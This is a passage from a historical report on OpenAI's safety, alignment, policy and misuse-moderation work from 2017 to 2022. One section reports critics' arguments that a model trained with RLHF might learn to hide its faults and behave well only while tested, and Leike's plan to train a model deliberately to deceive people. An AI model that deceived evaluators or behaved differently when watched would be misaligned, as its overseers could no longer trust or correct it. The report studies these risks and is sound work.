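They nevertheless considered it alignment research, mainly because it gave them practice. Earlier work had been theoretical or had used toy problems, whereas here real customers used models trained with the method, which revealed its failures. RLHF was also a component of several proposals for controlling systems more capable than people, including debate and recursive reward modelling. Christiano wrote that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they took no interest in what would go wrong afterwards. He argued that somebody had to make the basic method work before anyone would study its deeper faults.

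Part of the dispute was about motives. Habryka had written that people worked on InstructGPT and WebGPT mainly for capabilities reasons. Neel Nanda, another commenter, called this uncharitable, since several of the paper's authors clearly cared about safety. Hilton, who had led WebGPT, said he had wanted to explore ways of overseeing stronger systems and making them truthful. Habryka conceded that reasoning about motives was shaky and said he was surprised by how much safety concerns had driven WebGPT, but he did not change his view of its effects. He described the project as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and one of the worst directions for AI to take.

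Christiano replied that the WebGPT team had asked early on whether giving a model access to the web was dangerous, and that he had told them informally that the case for danger was very weak. He believed that a strong case would probably have stopped the project. He added that OpenAI was fairly likely to do risky things in other cases where the arguments against them were good.

The dispute over RLHF's effects sharpened after ChatGPT's release. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would have. He gave RLHF most of the credit because he saw it as almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying models had also improved a good deal since GPT-3, that ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was free and had a simple conversational format, and that training on good sample dialogues would have worked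 nearly as well. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Neither estimate can be tested, and Christiano was judging his own work. He is more persuasive on why ChatGPT succeeded, because InstructGPT was also trained with RLHF and had been on sale for most of a year before ChatGPT without causing nearly as much excitement.

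OpenAI's handling of practical alignment after ChatGPT supports Habryka's reading more than the work's origins do. Leike told Filan in July 2023 that many other teams had taken over the work and that it had become a project of probably more than a hundred people, because making ChatGPT a good product took far more effort than the alignment team could supply. He also said that RLHF had made models much more valuable commercially, which made companies more willing to fund the research behind it. Companies will fund alignment research generously when customers want the result, but this doesn't assure funding for research whose benefits are years away, which was the part Habryka wanted to count.

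InstructGPT is now obsolete, but its method became a routine stage in building chatbots. Developers have kept the general structure, but they now use AI models for much of the judging, and in mathematics and programming they often reward answers that a computer can check. In 2023, Leike already shared the widespread belief that RLHF in its original form would not scale, because it depends on people understanding in detail what the system is doing.

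### The plan of August 2022

OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, on 24 August 2022. They accepted the same limit on RLHF. They did not expect human feedback alone to be enough for AGI, and treated it as the first of three pillars of their approach.

The second pillar was to train AI systems to help people judge AI output. OpenAI's main approach was recursive reward modelling. A model first learns from human feedback to do something people can check, such as summarising a chapter. It then gives chapter summaries to a person judging a summary of the whole book, and that person's better-informed judgments train the next model. In principle the cycle can continue to harder tasks. OpenAI reported that people found 50 per cent more flaws in summaries on average when a model wrote critical comments on them. The comments helped even with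 summaries that people had written to be plausible but wrong.

Under the third pillar, the researchers hoped to hand over much of their own work to AI. They knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought one would be very hard to find. They proposed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to use it to help align the next one. They believed that judging research is much easier than producing it, so people could review the system's work. They also thought the system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, which should make it easier to align than a general one. They considered language models well suited to the task because the models had learned a great deal about human values from the internet and did not pursue goals of their own without further training.

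OpenAI listed several weaknesses in the plan. An AI assistant that helped with judging might magnify its own small biases. The hardest part of alignment might have little to do with the training signal that OpenAI was working on. The least capable system that could help with alignment might already be too dangerous to use unless the problem had been solved first, in which case the third pillar would be of little help. OpenAI also admitted that it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability, each of which had its own sub-team in 2019.

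*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a danger in the third pillar that the list had missed. An assistant that can do alignment research can also do capabilities research, and might speed up capabilities research more. When Filan interviewed him, Leike answered that far more people already worked on capabilities, so alignment, as the smaller field, would gain more if automation multiplied both efforts equally. Leike expected AI to become good at designing and running ordinary machine learning experiments anyway, and saw his team's task as automating the parts peculiar to alignment, such as deciding what to study when experts disagree. But if ordinary experiments are easier to automate, the gains would not be equal, because capabilities research would benefit first.

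### Failures that early tests might miss

OpenAI described its approach as an iterative, empirical process of aligning the strongest models available, finding where the methods failed, and fixing them. In the comments on Hilton's post, one critic argued that this could not work for the most important failures, because they would look like success until it was too late to learn from them. A system that scores well on an imperfect measure may go wrong only when it becomes powerful enough to exploit the imperfection. A deceptive system would behave well during testing, and a sudden jump in ability could make earlier results irrelevant. The critic thought RLHF made the problem worse because it rewards whatever looks good to a judge, and so favours models that hide their faults.

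Another commenter, Joe Collman, responded to Hilton's remark that OpenAI's leaders gave more weight to experiments than the critic did. He wrote that this weight makes no difference for a problem that produces no experimental evidence in time. He suspected that people were choosing which problems to work on based on a preference for experiments.

Hilton replied that the leaders knew most of these arguments but had come to different conclusions. Compared with their critics, they thought AI was more likely to improve gradually and were more hopeful about solving alignment by empirical methods. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, expected to see early examples of most of the feared failures, except the sudden jump, and thought the difficulty would be knowing how to fix them. He and Habryka debated this using rockets as an analogy. Habryka said that if he could launch a rocket every day without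 bad consequences, he would not need much theory, but that alignment is hard because nobody gets that many attempts. Ngo pointed out that astronauts landed on the Moon on the first attempt after plenty of practice at similar things.

The dispute is therefore about how closely today's models resemble the dangerous ones. OpenAI's plan was sensible if the resemblance is strong enough for each generation to give useful practice for the next, but otherwise it would produce years of encouraging results that meant little. OpenAI acknowledged this in its list of weaknesses, saying that it expected a fairly continuous transition but that lessons from InstructGPT might not carry over if there were major breaks. It did not say how anyone would recognise such a break beforehand, and another commenter complained that nobody at OpenAI had publicly explained why the approach should be enough.

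Leike gave a partial answer in 2023. His team would deliberately train a model to deceive people for a harmless purpose, such as getting someone to say a certain catchphrase, and measure how easily it learned. If a little training was enough, ordinary training might be close to producing deception by itself. Researchers can study some hidden failures this way before they occur, but only the ones somebody has thought to test for.

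### Sutskever's turn to safety

Hilton's post also contains an early sign of the reorganisation. To rebut the idea that OpenAI's leaders dismissed the risk of human extinction, he wrote that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had "recently pivoted to spending 50% of his time on safety". He added that the leaders had used several recent all-hands meetings to stress the need to expand safety work over time and to encourage staff to learn about alignment.

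Hilton was defending the company when he wrote this, and he did not say when the change happened or what Sutskever was doing with the time. But Altman, Murati and Leike saw the draft and would have known if the claim was false. Within a year Sutskever and Leike were leading the new Superalignment team together. Leike told Filan that it was basically the old scalable alignment group under another name. The team's central idea, an AI system that does alignment research, was already in the August 2022 plan. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later, so the chatbot's success may explain the new team's size and timing, but not where its leaders or its programme came from.

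## What did the policy research group do, and how much influence did it have?

While the alignment researchers worked on the models, OpenAI's policy staff worked on how the company should release them and how governments should respond. Jack Clark led the policy staff as policy director until he left for Anthropic in the winter of 2020. Miles Brundage joined from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in 2018 and later became head of policy research, though the date is uncertain.

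Clark, Brundage and their colleague Amanda Askell described the work in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in February 2019, *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. Clark called himself a translator. He spent perhaps half his time explaining AI to policymakers and others, because technology companies usually sent them lobbyists who understood politics but not the technology. Brundage and Askell did more of the research and only sometimes met officials.

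These jobs later separated. By August 2022 there were about 15 policy researchers. Hilton named only one sub-group in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a Governance team that advised the company's leaders on strategy for avoiding existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that OpenAI hired Anna Makanju, a former national security official in the Obama administration, to oversee its first outreach to governments. Meyer also mentioned an economic research team under Brundage in 2024, by which time Brundage's group was called AGI Readiness.

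### The case for publishing less

The group's central question, how much AI research to publish, predated Brundage's arrival. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), published in February 2018 while Brundage was still at Oxford, surveyed how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI over roughly the next five years. Three of its 26 authors, Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI.

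"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks better aimed and harder to trace. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster writes a deceptive message for one particular victim, and must choose between reaching many people and writing something convincing for each of them. Software that can write the messages lets the fraudster do both, so people who were not worth the effort before become targets.

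Machine learning researchers at the time published nearly everything, often including their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether they should sometimes delay or withhold a result, as computer security researchers do until the flaw they found is fixed. They didn't settle the question, but they proposed studying several options. Researchers could assess a paper's risks before publishing it, or share sensitive results only with trusted organisations. A company could also let customers use a model without giving them a copy of it. They also warned against using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial.

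### Withholding GPT-2

A year later, OpenAI faced this question with its own model, GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. When prompted with a topic that was common in that data, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish a much smaller version and withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code.

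OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It also expected such concerns to grow and thought the field would eventually need rules about what to publish. It therefore called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. Biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated what to publish, and OpenAI hoped its experiment would serve as a case study for similar discussions about AI. It knew that some other laboratories could reproduce the work, and wanted to give researchers time to discuss the problem first.

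Brundage told 80,000 Hours that others had withheld models before. OpenAI's new step was to say openly that misuse was the reason, in the hope that other laboratories would adopt the practice. Clark compared the announcement to a lawnmower company opening its publicity by admitting that its mower leaks oil. He thought journalists wanted to write more about the harmful side of AI and that the announcement would give them a way to do it.

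Many academics disliked the result. Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that some thought the danger was exaggerated and others suspected a publicity stunt. The digital rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected that hinting at dangers without supporting evidence was itself risky.

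In May the company began to release larger versions one at a time, which it called "staged release", and gave selected researchers early access to the versions it still held back. OpenAI first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters; the table uses the figures from its later documents.

| Month in 2019 | Newly public model | Share of full size | What else OpenAI published |
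|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | About half | A report on social impacts; a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | All | A stronger detector; an updated report |

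### What the staff watched for between stages

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, described how the company decided when to take each step. They sorted possible abusers into three levels of skill, from curious or ideologically motivated people with few resources, to programmers able to build a spam tool, to well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for governments. The staff watched websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns, and consulted security experts and defence and intelligence officials.

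The staff found people discussing misuse but almost nobody attempting it. Most of those discussing it showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The staff attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement, which means that the warning had caused much of the interest they were monitoring. Their method would miss governments and serious criminals, who do not plan on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this, and said that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

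Four universities and institutes studied unreleased versions of GPT-2 under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed articles that GPT-2 had written. In the August stage they reported that 72 per cent of one group found its articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. In a later test the researchers used a script instead of picking the best samples by hand, and readers gave the three larger models credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Some readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story sounded plausible.

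OpenAI said these scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because the last step added only 0.19 points. This is reasonable if the question is what one more release adds. But the step before it, which OpenAI had already taken in August, had added 0.65 points. A company that compares each model only with its predecessor can reach a dangerous level through a series of small increases.

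Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. Another laboratory's detector missed most of this material but almost never flagged human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from a single account were good grounds for suspicion.

OpenAI's own detector recognised text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time, which the company considered too low for a detector used alone. On a forum with a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds would flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. Only about 16 per cent of the flagged posts would be machine-written. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the minimum OpenAI thought a working system would need, the figure would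 be 91 per cent.

The staff also tracked other developers. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had meant to publish his copy but decided against it after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how feasible it was to reproduce the model. When OpenAI released the full model in November, others had already published larger ones. OpenAI finished the release process anyway, to give the field a complete test case, and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

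Solaiman and colleagues' conclusions were mostly about procedure. They had found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication and wanted better frameworks for it. OpenAI had needed to negotiate a separate agreement with each partner, which would not work at a larger scale. The paper also concluded that laboratories needed to tell one another about unpublished work, since OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far others had got in copying its model.

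### The argument of 2025

In a 2025 account of its approach to safety, OpenAI used GPT-2 as an example of an outdated way of thinking. The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, and had believed it could prepare only by practising on weak systems, treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It said this was why it had withheld GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, in which developers learn most by releasing each system and watching how people use it, an approach it called iterative deployment.

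Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused the company of rewriting history. He wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He said none of this had depended on AGI arriving suddenly. Nolan reported that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI's February announcement discussed fake news, impersonation and spam, but not a sudden leap. In the interview that day, Brundage said that evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world". He called the sharp division between short-term and long-term risks antiquated, because it assumed that AI would matter little until it suddenly mattered enormously. He can't have been rehearsing for a leap that he had just argued against. But six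 other people also signed the announcement, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, and some of them may have thought differently.

Brundage is less convincing when he says that the whole release followed the later philosophy. In February the company promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first described a staged release in May, which MIT Technology Review reported as a change in the company's stance on withholding the model. By the autumn Solaiman and colleagues, including Brundage, were writing that OpenAI had chosen a staged process and begun it in February, which makes the sequence seem more orderly than it was.

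OpenAI's claim that its caution was excessive has some support from its own staff, who concluded in 2019 that less skilled abusers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. Its claim about practice is also partly right, since it completed the November stage as a test case when larger models were already public. But it was practising how to publish, and it expected the risks to grow steadily.

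Brundage worried that the new version of events set up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when each release differs little from the last, and doubted that OpenAI's releases would. The lack of observed misuse in 2019 doesn't prove either side right, because GPT-2 may have been harmless or its misuse may have gone unnoticed.

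### Evidence in place of promises

In the GPT-2 episode, outsiders could not examine the model and had little choice but to trust OpenAI's account of it. In April 2019 some of the policy staff joined a workshop on this general problem. The workshop led to a report a year later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), which had 59 authors, ten of them from OpenAI.

They argued that companies' ethical principles were not binding and that outsiders usually couldn't tell whether a company kept to them. Airline passengers, they wrote, trust a manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety. AI developers should therefore make "verifiable claims", which they defined as statements that evidence could show to be false. They also hoped to weaken the pressure of competition, since a company that can check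 whether its rivals are taking care has less reason to cut corners itself.

The ten recommendations included outside audits, records of how developers built and used a system, payments to people who find bias or safety flaws, and more computing power for academics so that they could test companies' claims. The paper also recommended that companies share accounts of things that had gone wrong, since otherwise they had reason to report only successes. Another recommendation was red teaming, which the 2018 paper had already called a priority. The later paper said that people who had not built a system might find it easier to think like an attacker, and proposed a community of testers drawn from several companies.

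The 2020 paper admitted that somebody would have to pay for audits and that companies would resist exposing their secrets. Red teaming was the easiest recommendation for OpenAI to adopt, because a company can run a red team and publish the results while keeping control of both.

### DALL-E 2 and the first system card

OpenAI applied much of this to DALL-E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions, which it opened to a small number of trusted users in April 2022. It published a document called "Risks and Limitations" with the system. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI systems, the document summarised OpenAI's first findings on risks and the measures it had taken against them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) later called this document a system card. GPT-2 had come with a model card, which described the model and its known biases, while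 the DALL-E 2 document also covered safeguards built around the model. OpenAI later published a system card for GPT-4.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reported that users had made more than three million images by 18 May. The company adjusted its text filters and began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list. It opened a wider test version in July. OpenAI blocked violent, adult and political images and photorealistic faces of real people, and used software and staff to watch for abuse. It also changed how the system handled requests that did not state a person's race or sex, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal tests, users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

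OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 as a series of larger and larger models, and could not take one back once people had downloaded it. It kept DALL-E 2, a single model, on its own computers and gradually admitted more people, so it could change a filter overnight or shut someone out. It also learned from what its users did, whereas with GPT-2 it had searched forums for signs of what people might do with the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) contrasts DALL-E 2 with another image generator, Stable Diffusion, whose makers also began with hosted access, but somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

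Neither method could do much about competition. OpenAI acknowledged in its risk document that the preview, even if harmless in itself, might lead others to invest more in similar technology.

### Advice and decisions

None of the policy researchers has described having a veto. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* says the Governance team advised the leadership, and the wider policy group seems to have worked in the same way. Its influence depended on whether the leadership agreed with it. They agreed over GPT-2, and Clark and Brundage of the policy staff signed the February announcement alongside Amodei and Sutskever, the heads of research.

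The group's influence on the release of GPT-3 is harder to judge. In November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues predicted that somebody would eventually offer a public service for producing synthetic text in bulk. They called this a substantial threat because it would let unskilled people misuse the technology. Seven months later OpenAI opened a text service. It vetted customers' applications and let them use the model without having a copy of it, which was one of the options proposed in the 2018 paper. The service also earned money. The policy staff may have shaped it, or the company may have found that a safer way of releasing models was also the more profitable one. The two explanations are difficult to separate, a problem the 2018 paper had warned about.

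OpenAI's practice changed more clearly on testing for bias. It let vetted businesses use GPT-3 while scholars were still examining the model's prejudices. A journalist asked Sandhini Agarwal, a researcher on the policy team, whether this made sense. According to the article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, she replied that the two had so far happened in parallel and "maybe that should change for future models". OpenAI did change the order for DALL-E 2, which it studied and restricted before opening it to commercial users. However, Agarwal's reply did not announce a decision, and an outcry over GPT-3 may have mattered as much as anything her team said.

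The group could act more freely outside the company, at least at first. Clark presented OpenAI's views on synthetic media to Congress in 2019, and other laboratories, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, held back large models after GPT-2. Later the company became less comfortable with critical research. Meyer reported that Altman had rebuked the board member Helen Toner for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI. Toner never belonged to the policy group, though she was an author of both the 2018 and the 2020 reports. Brundage, who was a member, complained about limits on his own publications.

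Brundage's job had also become narrower. Meyer wrote that Brundage began with methods for testing AI safety and with present-day questions of national and international governance, and ended up working only on AGI. Meyer suspected this was partly because newly arrived senior political staff took over some of his subjects, but Brundage did not say so. When Brundage left in 2024, he repeated the 2020 report's argument that companies cut corners partly because they cannot verify one another's safety. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right about the leaders, they agreed with their adviser but did not treat his conclusion as a reason to stop. He still encouraged people to work there, because what employees say and do helps shape the company's culture.

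## Who dealt with the misuse of OpenAI's products?

The policy researchers advised on how to release a model, but other staff decided what each customer could do with it afterwards. That work began in June 2020, when OpenAI opened its API, a paid text service, as a private trial. OpenAI first decided whether to admit a developer to the trial, and later whether to approve the finished application in its production review.

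### Approving applications one at a time

By March 2021 customers had more than 300 applications running on GPT-3, which together produced 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take 37,500 people a full working day. But a small staff could examine 300 applications, so the reviewers concentrated on how customers had designed their products.

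A developer filled in a form, and OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or sometimes a refusal. Developers could send queries to a mailbox for "safety specialists", presumably the reviewers. Before a product went live, its developer had to add safeguards, such as verifying users, capping how fast they could generate text, or having a person check the output. OpenAI's staff also watched for misuse and tested applications for weaknesses. The company's first content filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. OpenAI set it to err on the side of caution and acknowledged that this caused more false alarms.

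OpenAI changed its rules often. Its *Usage policies* (2026) lists changes going back to February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not allow tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts. Two weeks later, it added detailed requirements for particular kinds of application.

In November 2021 OpenAI ended its waitlist for developers and let anyone in a supported country sign up and start experimenting. OpenAI (2021) said that progress with its safeguards had made this possible. Staff still reviewed each application before it went live. The company also listed the content it prohibited: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. It banned adult material because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones, and it intended to allow some uses of the banned categories as its filters improved.

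### What the staff expected and what they found

OpenAI had paid particular attention to influence operations, in which governments or other groups spread misleading material to change public opinion. In past campaigns, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited the length of text its models could produce.

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), eight OpenAI staff members reported that they had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. They had not foreseen some of this misuse, and had foreseen other kinds but not expected them to be so common. Their examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. In a pilot study of long texts, they found that length limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. They came to think that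 short posts that draw attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

The figure covers only the people OpenAI caught, and a careless spammer is easier to catch than a government that hides its work. The post is good evidence that spam and abusive role-play were common, but weak evidence that influence operations were rare. In the post, OpenAI asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

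They also admitted that OpenAI had at first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have. The company had also been slower to deal with misuse when it had no clear policy on it. Academic tests of language models were little help, because they often covered one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, or lumped everything together as "toxicity". Some omitted content that OpenAI had found to go along with misuse, such as erotica. The company therefore built its own tests and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories.

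The findings in OpenAI's post suggest that a few analysts can study how propagandists work and advise on the danger, but that dealing with hundreds of spammers and abusive users takes people to write rules for many kinds of content, software to find violations, and staff to investigate accounts and close them. OpenAI itself drew no conclusion about staffing in the post.

### Who did the work

OpenAI was hiring for this work by 2021. Rosie Campbell joined in the middle of that year to help set up safety policies and processes for the API, by her own account, and later moved to policy research. Customers had been using the API for about a year by then. Johannes Heidecke, who later headed Safety Systems, also joined in 2021, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, but his first job there is uncertain. Lilian Weng, of the Applied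 Research team, worked with colleagues on the software that screened text.

Dave Willner took charge of trust and safety at OpenAI in February 2022, according to *OpenAI's head of trust and safety steps down*. He had joined Facebook in 2008, where he wrote its first systematic content policies, and later built Airbnb's community policy team, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. The same source describes him as OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, after a period as a consultant to the company. If he was the first, OpenAI had sold access to its models for about 20 months before anyone held that post.

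His experience only partly applied to language models. On a social network, moderators decide whether to remove harmful posts that already exist. A language model writes harmful text only when somebody asks, so its operator can block the request, train the model to refuse, withhold the answer or close the account. After GPT-4's release, Willner and Todor Markov, an applied safety researcher, discussed the work on a podcast for people who do similar jobs. One of its hosts recalled in Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?* that, like moderators elsewhere, they had to think about how people would try to get round the rules. They also had urgent tasks, such as making sure that DALL-E did not draw penises on the day it launched.

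There is little public evidence of what Willner changed. According to *Dave Willner*, a career profile on The Org, he built up the team and managed the enforcement of its policies. OpenAI later called his work "foundational in operationalizing" its commitment to safe use, without giving examples. The company reorganised its rules for customers in March and June 2022, and relaxed its review of their products that autumn. He was in charge at the time, but OpenAI did not say whose idea these changes were, and the March revision may have begun before he arrived.

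Hilton listed two teams in August 2022, Applied Safety and Trust and Safety. Markov built content moderation tools, according to Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, while Willner's team enforced policies. Judging by this and the teams' names, Applied Safety probably supplied the software and Trust and Safety probably used it, although no public document sets out how they divided the work.

Policy researchers worked on misuse too. Sandhini Agarwal of the policy team helped to write both the March post and the paper on the moderation software, as did Tyna Eloundou and Steven Adler. Miles Brundage and Jan Leike also co-wrote the March post. Willner neither co-wrote it nor was thanked in it, perhaps because he had been in his job for only a month. So the fullest public account of the API's abuse came largely from the research side of the company, and it describes the period before he took over.

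### How the moderation tool worked

OpenAI published its new classifier in August 2022. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described its design in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight small networks, each of which gives the probability that a text belongs to one category. Five of the categories are broad, and the other three cover the worst cases: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence.

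The first difficulty was finding examples. In a sample of customers' prompts, only 0.04 per cent involved self-harm and 0.017 per cent contained hateful threats. Labellers reading at random would have needed almost 600,000 prompts to find 100 such threats. The researchers therefore used a method called active learning:

1. They took a large random batch of customers' text, masked personal information, and scored every item with the current classifier.
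2. They chose a mixture of random texts, texts that the classifier rated as probably harmful, and texts that it was least sure about.
3. People labelled these texts, and the researchers trained a new classifier on the results.

They tested the method over three rounds, choosing about 2,000 texts from 500,000 each time. About 40 per cent of the chosen texts fell into at least one prohibited category, compared with 3.4 per cent of texts chosen at random.

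Checking the labellers also required care, because a labeller who marked every random text as harmless would have been right about 97 per cent of the time. For each category, auditors instead looked at ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier had scored above 50 per cent. They combined the results in one number:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

P, or precision, is the share of texts marked as harmful that the auditors also judged harmful. R, or recall, is the share of the harmful texts that the labellers marked. A labeller who marks nothing has a recall of zero, however many harmless texts there are.

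The same two measures apply to the classifier. If its operator flags every text with a probability above 20 per cent, recall is high but the operator also catches many harmless texts. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent catches fewer harmless texts but lowers recall. Markov and colleagues plotted precision against recall for every threshold and reported the area under the curve. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of harmful texts in the sample. The researchers compared their tool with Perspective API, an established service from Google's sister company Jigsaw for detecting toxic comments.

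| Category | Text it should flag | Text it should allow | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Erotic content; sexual content involving minors | Sex education; medical text | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Hate | Derogatory stereotypes; calls for violence against a group | Neutral statements about a group; hate speech quoted for comment | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Violence | Threats; support for violence; extremely graphic violence | Neutral descriptions in context | 0.74 | 0.52 |
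| Harassment | Text that may torment or annoy individuals | None specified | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions; support for self-harm | None specified | 0.81 | No such category |

These scores favour OpenAI's tool, because OpenAI's labellers had applied the company's own definitions to the test texts. The comparisons for sexual content and harassment are also rough, because Perspective had no exact equivalent for those categories. On Jigsaw's data, Perspective mostly scored higher, for example 0.75 to 0.61 for threats, even though the researchers had trained OpenAI's tool on other examples from the same collection. The fairest tests used outside data on hate speech. OpenAI's tool did slightly better on tweets, at 0.65 to 0.60, and on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, at 0.91 to 0.88.

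Text from real customers helped more than sophisticated training techniques. Public datasets were of little use to the researchers, as they consist mostly of short posts from places such as Twitter, whereas the API's customers sent much longer texts. When the researchers added 60,000 labelled examples from customers, the self-harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.62 and the hate score from 0.55 to 0.84. Only a company with a running service could collect such examples, which supports OpenAI's claim that it learned things about misuse by releasing its models that it could not have learned from research alone. OpenAI says it obtained consent from every customer whose data it used.

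The researchers reduced the classifier's biases but could not eliminate them. An early version rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. The researchers wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank either with a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 artificial examples helped, but the word "gay" could still raise a text's hate score. Internal testers found that the "#" sign also raised the score, because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. Only about 5 per cent of the training texts were in languages other than English, and the researchers acknowledged that their categories reflected American conditions.

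Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) announced in *New and improved content moderation tooling* that customers could use the classifier for free, through a "Moderation endpoint", to check what OpenAI's models produced. Inworld, which makes AI characters, used it to keep the characters' conversation suitable for their audiences. The endpoint did not cover text from other companies' models, and OpenAI held back the harassment category, the weakest of the five broad categories, until it had been improved.

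### From approval to monitoring

Within three months of releasing the classifier, OpenAI gave up reviewing applications in advance. It had removed the checks in stages:

| Date | Change | What a developer still had to do before launch |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Private trial begins | Gain admission, then get the application approved |
| November 2021 | Waiting list ends | Get the application approved |
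| 25 October 2022 | Wait for approval ends | Submit the application for review and follow the rules |
| 9 November 2022 | Registration ends | Follow the rules |

During the short period when developers had to register but not wait, OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences and a video of less than two minutes. It also required them to send "end-user IDs", which identified the person behind each request, so staff could trace abuse to one user without having to cut off the whole product. After 9 November the company relied on software and staff to find violations once a product was in use.

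OpenAI said the change would prevent misuse more effectively and make it easier for developers to get started. A developer copied this explanation into a post on the company's forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, and asked whether the rules allowed applications that ran on each user's own OpenAI account. Another user replied that there was still no definite answer, whereas under the old system a reviewer would have had to decide.

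A spokesperson later said the company's other reasons were that staff had approved the overwhelming majority of applications and that monitoring had improved significantly over the previous year. The approval rate is a weak argument by itself, because developers who expected a refusal may never have applied, and reviewers approved some applications only after making the developers add safeguards. The case for monitoring is stronger, because a reviewer sees only what a developer plans, and the March post had described misuse that OpenAI's staff had failed to predict. But monitoring works only after somebody has used the model for harm, and it needs enough people to act on what the software finds.

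### What changed with ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after it ended registration. Until then, most people had used its text models through another company's product, and OpenAI could require that company to verify its users or keep them to one topic. ChatGPT's users dealt with OpenAI directly and could ask for almost anything, the kind of open-ended use that had made OpenAI's reviewers wary. OpenAI now had to provide the safeguards for its own product that it had required of its customers.

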